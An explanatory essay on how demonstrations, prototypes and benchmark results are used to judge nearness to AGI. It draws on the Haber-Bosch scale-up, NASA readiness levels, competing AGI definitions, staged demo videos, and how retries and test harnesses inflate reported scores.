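# How demonstrations and prototypes are used to judge progress toward AGI

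## What demonstrations, prototypes and full-scale devices are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, so people often judge how near it is from demonstrations, which are public or reported showings that a system did something at least once under stated conditions. They compare the demonstrated system to an early reactor, aircraft or computer that worked on a small scale and soon led to a full-scale device. In doing so, they infer the late stages of a technology from its early ones. Engineers have names for these stages and long experience with the problems that arise between them.

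The manufacture of ammonia, the starting material for most nitrogen fertilizer, is a well-documented example of a demonstration followed by a full-scale plant. On 2 July 1909, in Karlsruhe, the chemist Fritz Haber showed the German chemical company BASF that he could make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen. His assistant Robert Le Rossignol kept a sample in a sealed glass tube, which survives, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Sample of Haber's Synthetic Ammonia, 2 July 1909*. The first industrial-scale plant began production in September 1913, according to BASF's *Fertilizer out of thin air*. One of the company's first reactors made more than 800,000 metric tons over 55 years, an average of about 40 tons a day.

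Anyone who watched Haber's apparatus in 1909 and predicted a fertilizer industry would have been proved right within about four years. People have this pattern in mind when they reason about AGI, though they usually cite nuclear fission or powered flight. Governments and investors have to make decisions about a machine before it exists and can be measured, so they have only smaller systems to examine. A working system also settles whether an effect can happen at all, which argument alone rarely does.

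### From principle to product

People use "demonstration", "prototype" and "pilot" loosely in ordinary speech. The terms become more precise if we define each stage by what it tests that the previous stage did not.

The **principle** is the mechanism itself. In ammonia synthesis, high pressure shifts the balance of the reaction towards ammonia, and certain metal catalysts bring the reaction to that balance faster and at a lower temperature. Haber established both effects by measurement. A principle can be published years before anyone builds anything based on it.

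A **demonstration** tests whether the mechanism works in a real apparatus. It does not test how long the apparatus will run or what it costs. *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's rules for systems engineering, similarly defines a laboratory environment as one that takes no account of the conditions the system will meet in use, and where tests serve only to show the underlying principles. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, and it did not matter for a demonstration that the world's supply came to only a few kilograms.

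BASF asked the chemist Carl Bosch to turn the laboratory apparatus into a factory. His Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (Bosch, 1932), describes three problems he had to solve. He needed much cheaper hydrogen and nitrogen, a catalyst that was stable and obtainable, and an apparatus that could withstand the heat and pressure. The search for a catalyst grew over the years to 20,000 tests and ended with mixtures based on iron.

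A **prototype** is an early working version that engineers build to test a design, including particular parts and materials. It falls short of the final device in scale, reliability or cost. Haber had already tried a slightly larger production apparatus, which failed after an hour or two. Bosch's team then ran two steel tubes, with walls about 30 millimetres thick, inside a reinforced concrete chamber for safety. Each burst after 80 hours because hot hydrogen under pressure had entered the steel and removed the carbon that gave it strength.

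This problem had not appeared in the smaller laboratory converters. Twenty-four of them ran day and night for years with little trouble because, as Bosch explained, air cooling is enough in a small model to keep the outer, pressure-bearing parts stable. By March 1911, his team had a working converter that solved the problem by using separate layers to hold the gas and bear the pressure: a thin lining of soft steel and a strong outer jacket. Holes in the jacket let the hydrogen that seeped through the lining escape before it could do harm.

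A **pilot plant** is a small production system that a company runs mainly to learn about a process. It tests how the feed, reactor, pumps and separators work together, and it shows how the process's behaviour changes with size. Some of that change comes from geometry. A tank ten times as long, wide and high holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the wall area. Each litre then has a tenth as much wall through which to lose heat, so a reaction that stays cool in a flask can overheat in a tank.

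Making a device larger can also make it easier to run. Bosch found that above a certain size, converters with good heat exchange no longer needed continuous heating, because the heat of the reaction made up for the heat lost. A small trial can therefore make a full-scale device look easier or harder to make work than it is.

A **demonstration plant** is larger still and uses industrial equipment. It comes long after a demonstration in the everyday sense, so "this technology has been demonstrated" can describe two very different stages of development. Some industries also use "pilot plant" and "demonstration plant" interchangeably. The new test at this stage is whether the equipment can keep running at a tolerable cost. The compressors that Bosch could buy ran for no more than half a day without stopping. After years of work, his team had 3,000-horsepower machines that ran for six months between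 cleanings. A stoppage at any single point affected the entire plant and took hours to fix, and Bosch judged that the economics of the process depended entirely on smooth running.

The **product**, or full-scale device, is the finished thing in use. Only this stage can test whether people who depend on it get what they need from it year after year.

Real projects do not follow these stages strictly in order. Bosch's group worked on gases, catalyst and apparatus at the same time, and a firm copying a plant it already understands may skip the pilot. The order is still useful for identifying what remains untested after a given success.

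### NASA's technology readiness levels

NASA turned this kind of ordering into a scale. Stan Sadin, a researcher at the agency, conceived a version with seven steps in 1974, and NASA adopted the present nine in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. Each step is a technology readiness level (TRL). In plain words, the current definitions in NASA's rules come to this:

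| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principle |
| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, still without experimental proof |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory experiments bear out the critical function (proof of concept) |
| 4 | A rough assembly, or "breadboard", works in a laboratory |
| 5 | A more faithful version works in a relevant environment, meaning one that reproduces the most risky conditions of real use |
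| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype that deals with all critical scaling issues works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype of that quality works in the actual operating environment |
| 8 | The final product passes its tests for that environment |
| 9 | The final product has done its job in an actual mission |

A laboratory demonstration is at level 3 or 4. *Appendix VIII*, from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts such demonstrations around level 4. NASA assigns level 3 to an experiment that confirms one critical function and level 4 to parts that work together on the bench. Haber's apparatus would have been at level 3 or 4. In NASA's aeronautics work, a technology moves from fundamental research to systems research at roughly this stage, so a good laboratory demonstration tends to mark the start of the engineering.

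NASA's *Appendix G Technology Assessment/Insertion*, part of the agency's engineering handbook, describes rating a technology as a matter of determining what someone demonstrated and under what conditions. The steps between levels need not be equal in time, money or difficulty, so level 4 does not mean four-ninths of the way. NASA assesses the work still ahead with a separate procedure, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty Assessment, because a team can know exactly where its project stands and have little idea how hard the next step will be. One of NASA's successes, a saw-toothed nozzle edge that makes jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a rise that NASA manager Fay Collier called "almost meteoric".

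Under another rule in the same handbook, a system rates no higher than its least mature element. This matters for any argument from a demonstration. In 1909 Haber's reaction worked, but no known way of making hydrogen was both cheap and clean enough for a factory, so the factory as a system rated well below the reaction itself.

The other concerns proven technology that engineers move into a new setting. NASA drops such a component to level 5, at least at first, however long it has served elsewhere. For example, the makers of Bosch's compressors had proved them on air, in mines and air-liquefaction plants, where leaks did not matter. With hydrogen, a leak cost money and could cause an explosion.

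The meaning of "prototype" also varies. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, an older NASA list for information systems, places a standalone prototype at level 4. NASA's current rules reserve "prototype unit" for something that shows form, fit and function at a scale representative of the final product in its operating environment. Two engineers could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree on whether it is a prototype. Someone who calls an AI system a prototype of AGI could be using either sense of the word.

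### AGI as the full-scale device

These stages are all defined by the device the builders want in the end. BASF knew it wanted to make ammonia in bulk at a price farmers would pay. A bomb has to explode with a certain force, and an aircraft has to carry a load over a certain distance. Builders can write down such requirements in advance, and outsiders can later check whether the device meets them.

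AGI has several definitions and no agreed test. The definitions differ on whether a system must match an ordinary adult, a skilled professional, or the best people in each field. They also differ on whether it must handle most cognitive tasks or most economically valuable work, and whether that work includes physical labour. Some definitions require only ability, while others also require the system to be in use. Some researchers prefer several levels to a single threshold, as in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework.

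Suppose that a system drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions as well as a typical professional, but cannot learn an unfamiliar job over several months as a new employee would, and that nobody has yet put it to work. Someone who defines AGI by performance on a broad set of tests might say that it has arrived, while someone who defines it as a system that could take over most jobs might say that a large part of the problem has not been addressed. They could agree on everything the demonstration showed and still disagree widely about what remains. Some disagreements about how close AGI is come from differing definitions like these, and further demonstrations will not settle them.

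The looseness of the term "AGI" causes the most trouble in the upper half of the readiness scale. From level 5 onwards, NASA's definitions refer to the environment in which the final product will operate, which depends on what the product is for. Levels 3 and 4 require only a principle and a laboratory. It is therefore fairly clear what it would mean to demonstrate a principle that might lead to AGI, but much less clear what a prototype of AGI in a relevant environment would be. This difficulty recurs whenever anyone applies readiness levels to AI. The question of how near AGI is still has meaning, but anyone who asks it has to choose one definition and keep to it throughout the argument.

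### The argument in numbered form

Written out, the reasoning from a demonstration to the nearness of AGI goes like this:

1. This system shows that principle X works.
2. AGI is X at a larger scale plus known engineering.
3. The remaining work is small.
4. So AGI is near.

In current debates X is often something like learning from text at scale. People seldom state all four lines of the argument. They show the system, name the historical parallel, and leave the audience to infer the steps in between. The full argument contains separate claims about possibility, route, distance and date, and a demonstration is much more direct evidence about possibility than about the other three.

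Premise 3 does not follow from the two before it, because engineers may understand every remaining task and still need decades and a fortune to carry them all out. The conclusion can also be true when premise 2 is false, as it was for ammonia. The engineering was not known in 1909. Bosch said of the apparatus that there were "no examples in industry", and his team had to develop the lined converter, reliable hydrogen compressors and many of the measuring instruments. A sceptic who said at the time that the engineering was unknown would have been right, but would have been wrong to infer that a plant was decades away. BASF put a very large staff on the problem and had its plant in about four years.

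Failures can also mislead. Flavell-While's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch* recounts that Henry Le Chatelier was the first to suggest fixing nitrogen under high pressure, but gave up after a bad laboratory explosion. The problem was his equipment; the principle was sound, and Haber had it working within a few years of taking it up.

Each line of the argument calls for its own kind of check:

- **Premise 1:** settle exactly what the demonstration is supposed to prove, then find out how its makers produced it.
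- **Premise 2:** ask whether the comparison with an earlier technology holds, and whether the method extends to what the system cannot yet do.
- **Premise 3:** measure the gap between a system that succeeds when shown and one that people can depend on.
- **Conclusion 4:** estimate how long the remaining work may take, and decide how far this one demonstration should move an estimate that already rested on other evidence.

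## Stating what a demonstration is supposed to prove

Someone who points to an AI system as a sign that AGI is near may be claiming up to four things: that AGI is possible, that this system's method leads to it, that little work remains, and that it will come soon. People often shift from one claim to another within a paragraph, although each needs more evidence than the one before.

One real success is enough to prove that something is possible. In 1909, Haber showed that an apparatus could make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen. To claim that a method will lead to a larger goal, people need a reason to think it will keep working where nobody has yet tried it. This was easier for Haber because a laboratory and a factory make the same substance, so the open question was how to make more of it. An AI system that answers exam questions has not made a small quantity of AGI in that sense. Anyone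 who claims that the same method will lead to AGI has to show, among other things, that answering questions and running a hospital ward differ only in degree.

Estimating how far away a goal is requires a list of what is missing and some idea of how hard each item is. Bosch could not have written that list in 1909, because he had not yet found out what hot hydrogen would do to his steel tubes. Estimating when the goal will be reached also requires knowing the size of the workforce, the budget and the pace of work.

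Each claim assumes the earlier ones, so an observer can't be more confident in a later claim than in an earlier one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she is 95% sure AGI is possible. If it is, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the demonstrated method leads to it. If the method does lead there, she thinks there is a 60% chance that little work remains, and if little remains, a 70% chance that it will take less than five years. Her confidence is then 57% in the route (0.95 × 0.60), about 34% in the distance, and about 24% in the date. She should bet against the date even though she thinks each step is more likely than not. AGI might still arrive within five years by some other method, but then this demonstration would not have been the reason to expect it.

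### Birds, brains and existence proofs

An existence proof is a single case that shows something is possible. Birds are the usual example for flight. Long before anyone built an aircraft, people could see birds fly, which was enough to refute any argument that heavier-than-air flight broke a law of nature.

Birds flew in 1500 just as they did in 1900, so they gave no indication of when people would build an airplane. They were also a poor guide to its design. A bird gets both lift and thrust by flapping its wings, whereas an airliner has fixed wings for lift and separate engines for thrust. Someone watching a gull also could not tell whether the missing piece was a better wing, a lighter engine or a means of steering.

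Arguments about AGI use the human brain as proof that general intelligence is physically possible. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". The brain has about 1.4 kilograms of tissue and runs on roughly 20 watts, so no physical law can require more mass or power than that for general intelligence. Concluding that AGI is possible also requires the premise that a computer can do whatever the tissue does that matters for intelligence.

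Brains have also been available as evidence throughout the history of AI. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind (Roitblat, 2025, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*). Brains were just as good evidence for that forecast as they are for one made today.

AGI also does not have to work the way the brain does. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, asked for systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) drops that requirement. It points out that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, have succeeded without needing to learn as people do.

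People can learn more about how to achieve flight or intelligence from a machine than from a bird or a brain, because the machine's builders know what they did. However, a machine proves only that what it did is possible under the conditions in which it did it. A model that passes a bar exam shows that a machine can pass the exam, but the claim that it could practise law is separate and larger.

### The claim that AGI is already here

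Some writers claim that present systems are already AGI. If they are right, that settles whether AGI is possible, what route leads to it and how far away it is. Whether they are right depends almost entirely on what counts as AGI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) supports the claim in its title by comparing ChatGPT and its rivals to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Programmers could give ENIAC instructions that ran in sequence, repeated in loops or depended on conditions, which made it a general-purpose machine, unlike its predecessors. Later computers were far faster, more reliable and easier to use, but ENIAC was already general. On this view, the language models of 2023 had crossed a similar threshold. They could discuss almost any topic, perform many tasks, work with images and sound as well as text, switch between dozens of languages, and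 take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

The two writers concede that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, and that a model that had passed the exams for lawyers or doctors was still not fully qualified to be either. In a LinkedIn post reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*, Norvig summarized the position by saying that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", much as powered flight arrived at Kitty Hawk in 1903.

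The comparison is persuasive partly because "general-purpose" has an exact meaning for computers. The mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind can, given a description of that machine. It is still universal if it is slow. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a reply posted under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that Turing would have applied this idea to intelligence. If intelligence means behaving in ways that suit the circumstances, it presumably includes doing so quickly enough, so a slow universal machine might be much less intelligent than the machine it imitates.

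Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe general intelligence as continuous and as something to judge with a scorecard, but they also see a real break between narrow systems and general ones, because a general system can do tasks its designers never envisaged. This difference is real and testable, but it does not show how well the system does those tasks. Morris and colleagues disagree with them on this point, because they consider a model that can write code but is not reliably correct to have generality without enough performance. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, criticized Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's article more harshly, calling it an "epic act of goal-post shifting".

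A reader who accepts the ENIAC comparison still learns little about how much work remains. Accepting it means agreeing to call an early machine with serious faults "AGI", which does not change the work needed to remove those faults.

Earlier in 2023, a team of Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck had made a more cautious claim. After testing an early version of GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks, they reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence and said they regarded the model as an early and still incomplete version of AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More examples of the same kind would not have settled that disagreement.

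The fullest recent defence of the arrival claim is a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then reject conditions that they think people impose on machines but not on one another. In their view, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, think as humans do or surpass them. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside the head, and the four want machines judged the same way.

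Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson, who described their comment for the University of California. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation, the level of the Turing test, in which judges exchange text with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In March 2025, other researchers at the university found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly anyone makes. Chen and his co-authors think that leading models have passed the lower two tiers, and that most people are credited with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

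Several philosophers objected, some of them in the replies at Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines AGI by what humans can do but later calls it "anthropocentric bias" to ask for human abilities that involve a body. He allows that an alien who could communicate only by radio might well be intelligent, but says it would not have AGI as the four defined it. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the argument slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The four also assume that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nobody does, under which even the brain would not show that general intelligence is possible.

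Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. In principle, an enormous table of stored replies could pass any typed test, yet no one would call the table intelligent. How a system came about is therefore relevant evidence of whether it is intelligent. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

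If AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, Maudlin's table would qualify, so his example does not refute a claim that AGI, defined this way, has arrived. No one could build the table, since it might have to be larger than the visible universe. His point about origins is more useful for judging real systems, because how a model came to give right answers is a clue to whether its next answers will be right.

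By September 2026, the claim that AGI had arrived was being made at a product launch. At a briefing on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a news report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that contracts no longer depended on the term and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". It is hard to see what test result could count for or against a claim in that form.

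### Doubts about a finishing line

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to declare that AGI has arrived. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, after several commentators had called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI. They argue that the atomic bomb was a proper milestone because an explosion left no doubt that it worked and it affected the war immediately. They don't expect AGI to offer such clear proof or have such an immediate effect.

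They ask the reader to imagine a system built like o3 but far more competent, one that always finds the right web page and runs the right code. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and win. Such a system might satisfy several definitions of AGI, but it still could not learn a new skill from experience without further training, and they expect it would fail badly at many real jobs.

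Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people care about AGI for its effects but have to define it by properties of a system. Whether a system meets a definition based on effects, such as outperforming humans at most paid work, depends as much on the state of the world as on the machine. For example, however able an AI system is, it cannot do all of a medical researcher's job if society does not let it run experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build for the test. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

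This is a good argument against treating a company's declaration of AGI as an event, but a weaker one against asking how near AGI is. No particular birthday turns a child into an adult in any deep sense, yet a seventeen-year-old is still closer to adulthood than a five-year-old. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, but that is a forecast about use and doesn't tell us how soon the capability might come. They grant that AI systems might become able to improve themselves without limit and want early warning of it, though they doubt that any definition of AGI would identify that moment.

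Roitblat doubts that there is a scale of progress toward AGI. He argues that counting solved problems cannot measure progress, because a pocket calculator can solve a nearly endless number of them. General intelligence includes working out how to frame a problem, which he thinks often depends on an insight that no step-by-step procedure will produce.

His example is a chequerboard with two opposite corners cut off, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. They cannot, because every domino covers one square of each colour and the two missing corners were the same colour. Someone who hasn't noticed this could try arrangements for a very long time without getting measurably closer to the answer. If AGI depends on insights of that kind, demonstrations made the year before it arrives might look no more promising than those made twenty years before.

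Roitblat adds that it is a fallacy to infer general intelligence from a passed test, because a system that had learned the answers could also pass. This is logically correct, though a passed test can make general intelligence more probable without proving it. His doubts about measuring progress on a scale also count against pessimists. If nobody can measure the distance to general intelligence, there is no basis for calling it long, and Roitblat writes that only a small step may remain once the necessary insights have occurred. He separately doubts current models because people frame the problems and supply the methods while the models only adjust numbers. That objection concerns the route to general intelligence, and he made it about the systems of early 2025.

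### Potential and deployment

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the opposite view from Roitblat and lay progress out on a grid, with generality (narrow or general) on one side and performance on the other. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, and a "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. In 2023 the team rated ChatGPT and similar models as Emerging AGI and placed no system at a higher general level.

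Under the framework, a system that can do the required tasks at the required level is AGI at that level, whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose a system could prescribe medicines as safely as a good doctor, but the law forbade it to. If the definition required systems to actually replace human labour, the law would affect whether this one counted as AGI. Because the framework doesn't require deployment, a demonstration could in principle establish AGI before any customer had relied on the system. NASA, by contrast, reserves its top readiness level for a product that has done its job in an actual mission.

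The rule applies only if the test tasks are "ecologically valid", meaning that they resemble things people value in real life, a condition that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats. This condition matters because a test covers only some of the abilities that real tasks require. When a person passes a law exam, examiners can assume a range of related abilities that they did not test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that no one can assume this of a model trained on that type of question. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could simulate the messiness of real work well enough to check for those abilities without deploying the system.

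So the rule is sensible for legal and social barriers but riskier for technical ones. Bosch's burst tubes were a technical fault that years of trouble-free running in small converters had not revealed. An AI system could likewise have faults that appear only in long use, and a laboratory test would then overstate its potential.

A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keep the questions private so that they could not have appeared in its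 training data, and have outside auditors check the results. A broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions.

The result is a profile of ten scores, each showing what share of the human sample the system outperforms. A demonstration can then be matched to the faculties it tests. An impressive result in mathematics, for example, is evidence about reasoning and problem solving but leaves learning and social cognition largely unexamined. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They keep tests of deployment separate and consider them a necessary complement. The method is still a plan, since the profiles they published are of hypothetical systems and they found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social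 cognition.

### One system, several verdicts

Because the levels are ranked, they show how far apart some well-known definitions of AGI are. Morris and colleagues place the generality that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered sufficient for AGI at the Emerging level. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is closer to Virtuoso, three levels above Emerging.

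The choice of comparison group matters nearly as much as the choice of definition. Suppose only 2% of adults can write software. A system that writes software better than 98.5% of all adults is then better than only 25% of programmers, and its developers could truthfully report either figure.

Aguilera Briones took a single claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it under six positions on what AGI is:

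| What the position counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Better results than people on selected tasks | AGI, if one accepts the tasks as broad enough |
| Ability to replace people in economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence of broad labour substitution |
| Place on a graded scale such as Levels of AGI | "Emerging", short of "Competent" |
| Match with an educated adult across all the main mental abilities | Not AGI, with long-term memory among the gaps |
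| Efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks | Not AGI |
| No single definition, because the term is a matter of values | No yes-or-no answer |

He chose and scored the positions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the table illustrates how verdicts differ but is not a guide to the newest models. The entry on unfamiliar tasks is the most outdated. It relied on a 2025 competition in which the best submission solved 24% of a private set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on the harder ARC-AGI-3, though how much better depends on the software around the model.

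METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists another kind of definition of AGI, based on economic effects such as generating $100 billion in profits. Only a company's accounts, not a demonstration, could show that a system had met that definition.

A numerical definition of AGI makes claims about how far away it is easier to state and to overstate. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues score systems from 0% to 100% across ten abilities. GPT-4 gets 27%, and GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, gets 57%. That is a gain of roughly 12 points a year, and at that rate the remaining 43 points would take a little over three and a half years, which would put AGI in early 2029. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so extending each ability's score separately, rather than the total, would mean that AGI never arrives.

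Newer systems can be just as uneven. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its researcher Noam Brown claimed the model surpassed top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agreed that it could solve extremely hard problems but found that it had great difficulty working out what its user wanted. The model might meet a definition of AGI based on results on hard problems, yet show a serious weakness in a cognitive profile that included social cognition.

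## Checking how a demonstration was produced

Two companies could publish near-identical videos of a robot folding a shirt, even if one robot folds shirts all day and the other did it once, on the fortieth try, while an engineer off camera steered the arm. Nobody could tell the two apart from the footage, so a viewer has to ask whether the event was real and live, how many attempts the makers made, what help the system had, whether the task was new to it, who chose the task, and whether anyone independent has repeated the result.

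In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Rodney Brooks draws on almost five decades of building robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He writes that graduate students in a laboratory want to show that their technique is plausible, so they do everything in their power to nurse the robot through the demonstration. They will also eagerly explain what they built and what could come next, so he isn't accusing them of dishonesty. But people who see only a video miss that explanation and have no data on how general the solution is or how many takes the makers needed. Brooks adds that some videos show a robot under remote control or are sped up many times.

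### Staged and edited videos

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself through Californian streets. The video opened with a statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Six years later Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming under oath in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that engineers had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand and that drivers had taken over during test runs. The car had also hit a fence in the company's car park during an attempt to show it parking itself. Elluswamy testified that Tesla had meant to portray what it could build into the system, not what customers could buy in 2016.

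In his testimony, he defended the video as a claim about what was possible. A viewer who read the opening text would more naturally have taken it as a claim about how far off that capability was, and the map, the interventions and the fence are all relevant to that second claim.

Google's December 2023 video of its Gemini model had a different fault. Gemini appeared to watch a person's hands and chat about them in real time, but Google later confirmed that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In one scene, a hand silently makes the shapes for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game at once. In the version that Google's developers wrote up, the model got pictures of all three shapes together and a hint that it was looking at a game. Google admitted in a note under the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. The model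 did recognise the game, but under much easier conditions than the video showed.

The usual signs that a demonstration video was edited or staged are cuts, the lack of a visible clock, and small print saying that responses were "shortened". An unbroken take with a visible clock rules out some kinds of manipulation, but it doesn't rule out a remote operator controlling the system.

### The arithmetic of selection

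A real, unedited video can still mislead if the makers filmed many attempts and published only the best. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The makers of a system that works 10% of the time therefore have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of filming at least one success in 20 attempts.

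| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Private retries make a successful demonstration weaker evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose one system works 90% of the time and another works 10% of the time. If the makers announce a single attempt in advance, the reliable system is nine times as likely to succeed, so a success is strong evidence that the system is the reliable one. If the makers can try 20 times in private and release a video of a success, the reliable system is practically certain to produce one and the unreliable system has an 88% chance. The reliable system is then only about 1.14 times as likely to produce the video, so the video barely helps the audience tell which system they are seeing.

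Real attempts are rarely independent. A robot that can't see glass will fail on a wine glass every time, however many takes its makers film. They do better by choosing a different object, which is also a form of selection, but of tasks rather than takes.

Test scores also depend on how they were produced. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The rate at which the model made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave *Fortune* a more innocent explanation, that settings and grading are often still changing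 in the last hours before a launch.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, which roughly limits how much re-running a test and reporting the best score can inflate a result. If repeated runs scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will on average be about 2.3 points too high. That could reverse a close ranking between two models, but it can't raise a score from 30% to 60%.

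Hidden failures matter much less when someone can recognise a success easily and reliably. If a system writes 1,000 attempted proofs and a proof-checking program accepts one, the system has still proved the theorem, and the 999 failures wasted only computing time. A robot that drops nine plates out of ten can't discard its failures this way. Evaluators therefore need to consider the number of attempts together with the consequences of a failure and who has to notice it.

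### Help from people and software

Human help often goes unseen even after a system has left the laboratory. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks writes that both of San Francisco's large driverless car fleets relied on remote staff to help cars out of trouble every couple of minutes. He also describes supermarkets without checkouts where people in India spent an hour or more per customer watching videos to see what had gone into the basket. In such cases, finding out how much the help contributes requires removing it and measuring the system's performance again.

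ARC Prize, a foundation that makes tests for AI, did something close to this with GPT-6 Astra. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and a system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with those people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test).

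The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record of a long game (OpenAI calls this compaction). The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, on games it does not publish:

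| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That is the best of the six adapter results, but they average 98.3%, so choosing the best made little difference. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, and nearly all the difference between that and 99.9% comes from the memory features. News outlets, including The Next Web by its own admission, then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% on the same harness is still enormous.

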